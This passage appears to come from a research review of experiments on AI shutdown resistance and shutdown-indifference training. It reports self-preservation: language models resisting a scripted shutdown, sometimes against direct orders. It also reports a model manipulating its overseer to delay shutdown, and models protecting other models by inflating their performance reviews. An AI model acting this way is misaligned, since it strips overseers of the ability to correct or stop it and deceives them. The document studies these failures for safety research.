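The experiments tested this on levels or prompts the agents hadn't seen. Usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length was, from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split).

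| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, indifference training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, indifference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, first learning method (PPO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent, second learning method (A2C) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model (Llama-3.2-3B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The indifference therefore carried over fairly well to new examples of the same task. For the gridworld agents, neutrality fell from about 0.84 in training to about 0.76 in the test. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. The language model's test was easier, since it used the same kind of multiple-choice question with larger coins.

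Cullen and colleagues also tried questions in which the language model could influence the person deciding when to shut it down. In one prompt, leaving the overseer alone gave a 0.9 chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 0.1 chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer changed the chances to 0.25 and 0.75 but cut the coins to 8 and 30. This raises the average slightly, from 23.5 to 24.5 coins, but only by making a late shutdown more likely. The model gets fewer coins for either shutdown time, so a model that treated the odds of shutdown as fixed would never influence the overseer here.

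Across 100 such prompts, the model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the one trained for indifference did so 47 per cent of the time. This is a large improvement but weak evidence that the model had learned to leave its overseer alone, because there were only two options and a model that had learned to choose at random would influence the overseer about 50 per cent of the time. Cullen and colleagues plan to test the broader behaviour in later work.

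These experiments did not use an impact penalty, so they don't test an exemption, but the reward formula could provide one. Suppose designers subtracted a penalty of 1 from every run that ended early. The best short run might then be worth 1 instead of 2, but *m* would also fall to 1, so the ratio would still be 1 and the penalty would no longer favour long runs. This works only while the penalty is smaller than the value of the coins. If it were larger, *m* would be negative and the agent would earn more by collecting less.

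### Written permission to shut down

For a language model, the simplest exemption is a written instruction to allow shutdown. Palisade Research ran the maths-problem tests that Thorstad described, in which a script shuts the model down partway through. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports the first results, and *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) gives a longer account. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a small replication with 100 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs in which a model resisted shutdown.

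| Model and test | No instruction | Told to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first results | 79% | Not given here |
| o3, as Thorstad reports | 88–95% | 2% |
| GPT-5, as Thorstad reports | 88–95% | 0% |
| Grok 4, as Thorstad reports | 88–95% | 72% |
| o4-mini, BlueDot | Not given here | About 15% |
| Highest rate in Schlatter et al. | Not given here | 97% |

The range of 88 to 95 per cent covers all three models in Thorstad's account. The same kind of instruction almost eliminated resistance in some models and had little effect in others. The models named in the table all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

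Palisade's explanation is that models resist shutdown because they have an unfinished task. This fits the high rates of resistance when models aren't told to allow shutdown, but it doesn't explain why some ignore a direct order. The order may have been unclear or seemed less important than the task. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade tried a stricter order saying that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but often didn't disappear, so ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation.

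A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offered another explanation that matters more for exemptions. In the prompt, the instruction to solve the problems came first, followed by shutdown as a condition under which the model could stop. Models may focus on the main rule and underweight the exception. The reader suggested reordering the instructions to see whether the rate of resistance changed. If this explanation is right, an impact penalty written as "avoid irreversible changes, except when operators shut you down" could fail in the same way.

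Schlatter et al. also found, to their surprise, that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is a practical problem for a permanent exemption, which developers would want to write once and apply to every conversation.

These tests cover a written exception for shutdown, but it is an exception to finishing a task rather than to a rule about irreversible change. A direct test would tell models to avoid irreversible actions, include permission for shutdown in only half the prompts, and compare how often the models resisted shutdown with and without that permission.

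Such a permission may also be too narrow. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz on seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven acted at significant rates to protect other models from shutdown, for example by inflating those models' performance reviews. An instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down" doesn't cover this behaviour. An impact penalty that exempts only the agent's own shutdown would have the same gap, because it could still count another agent's shutdown as damage to avoid.
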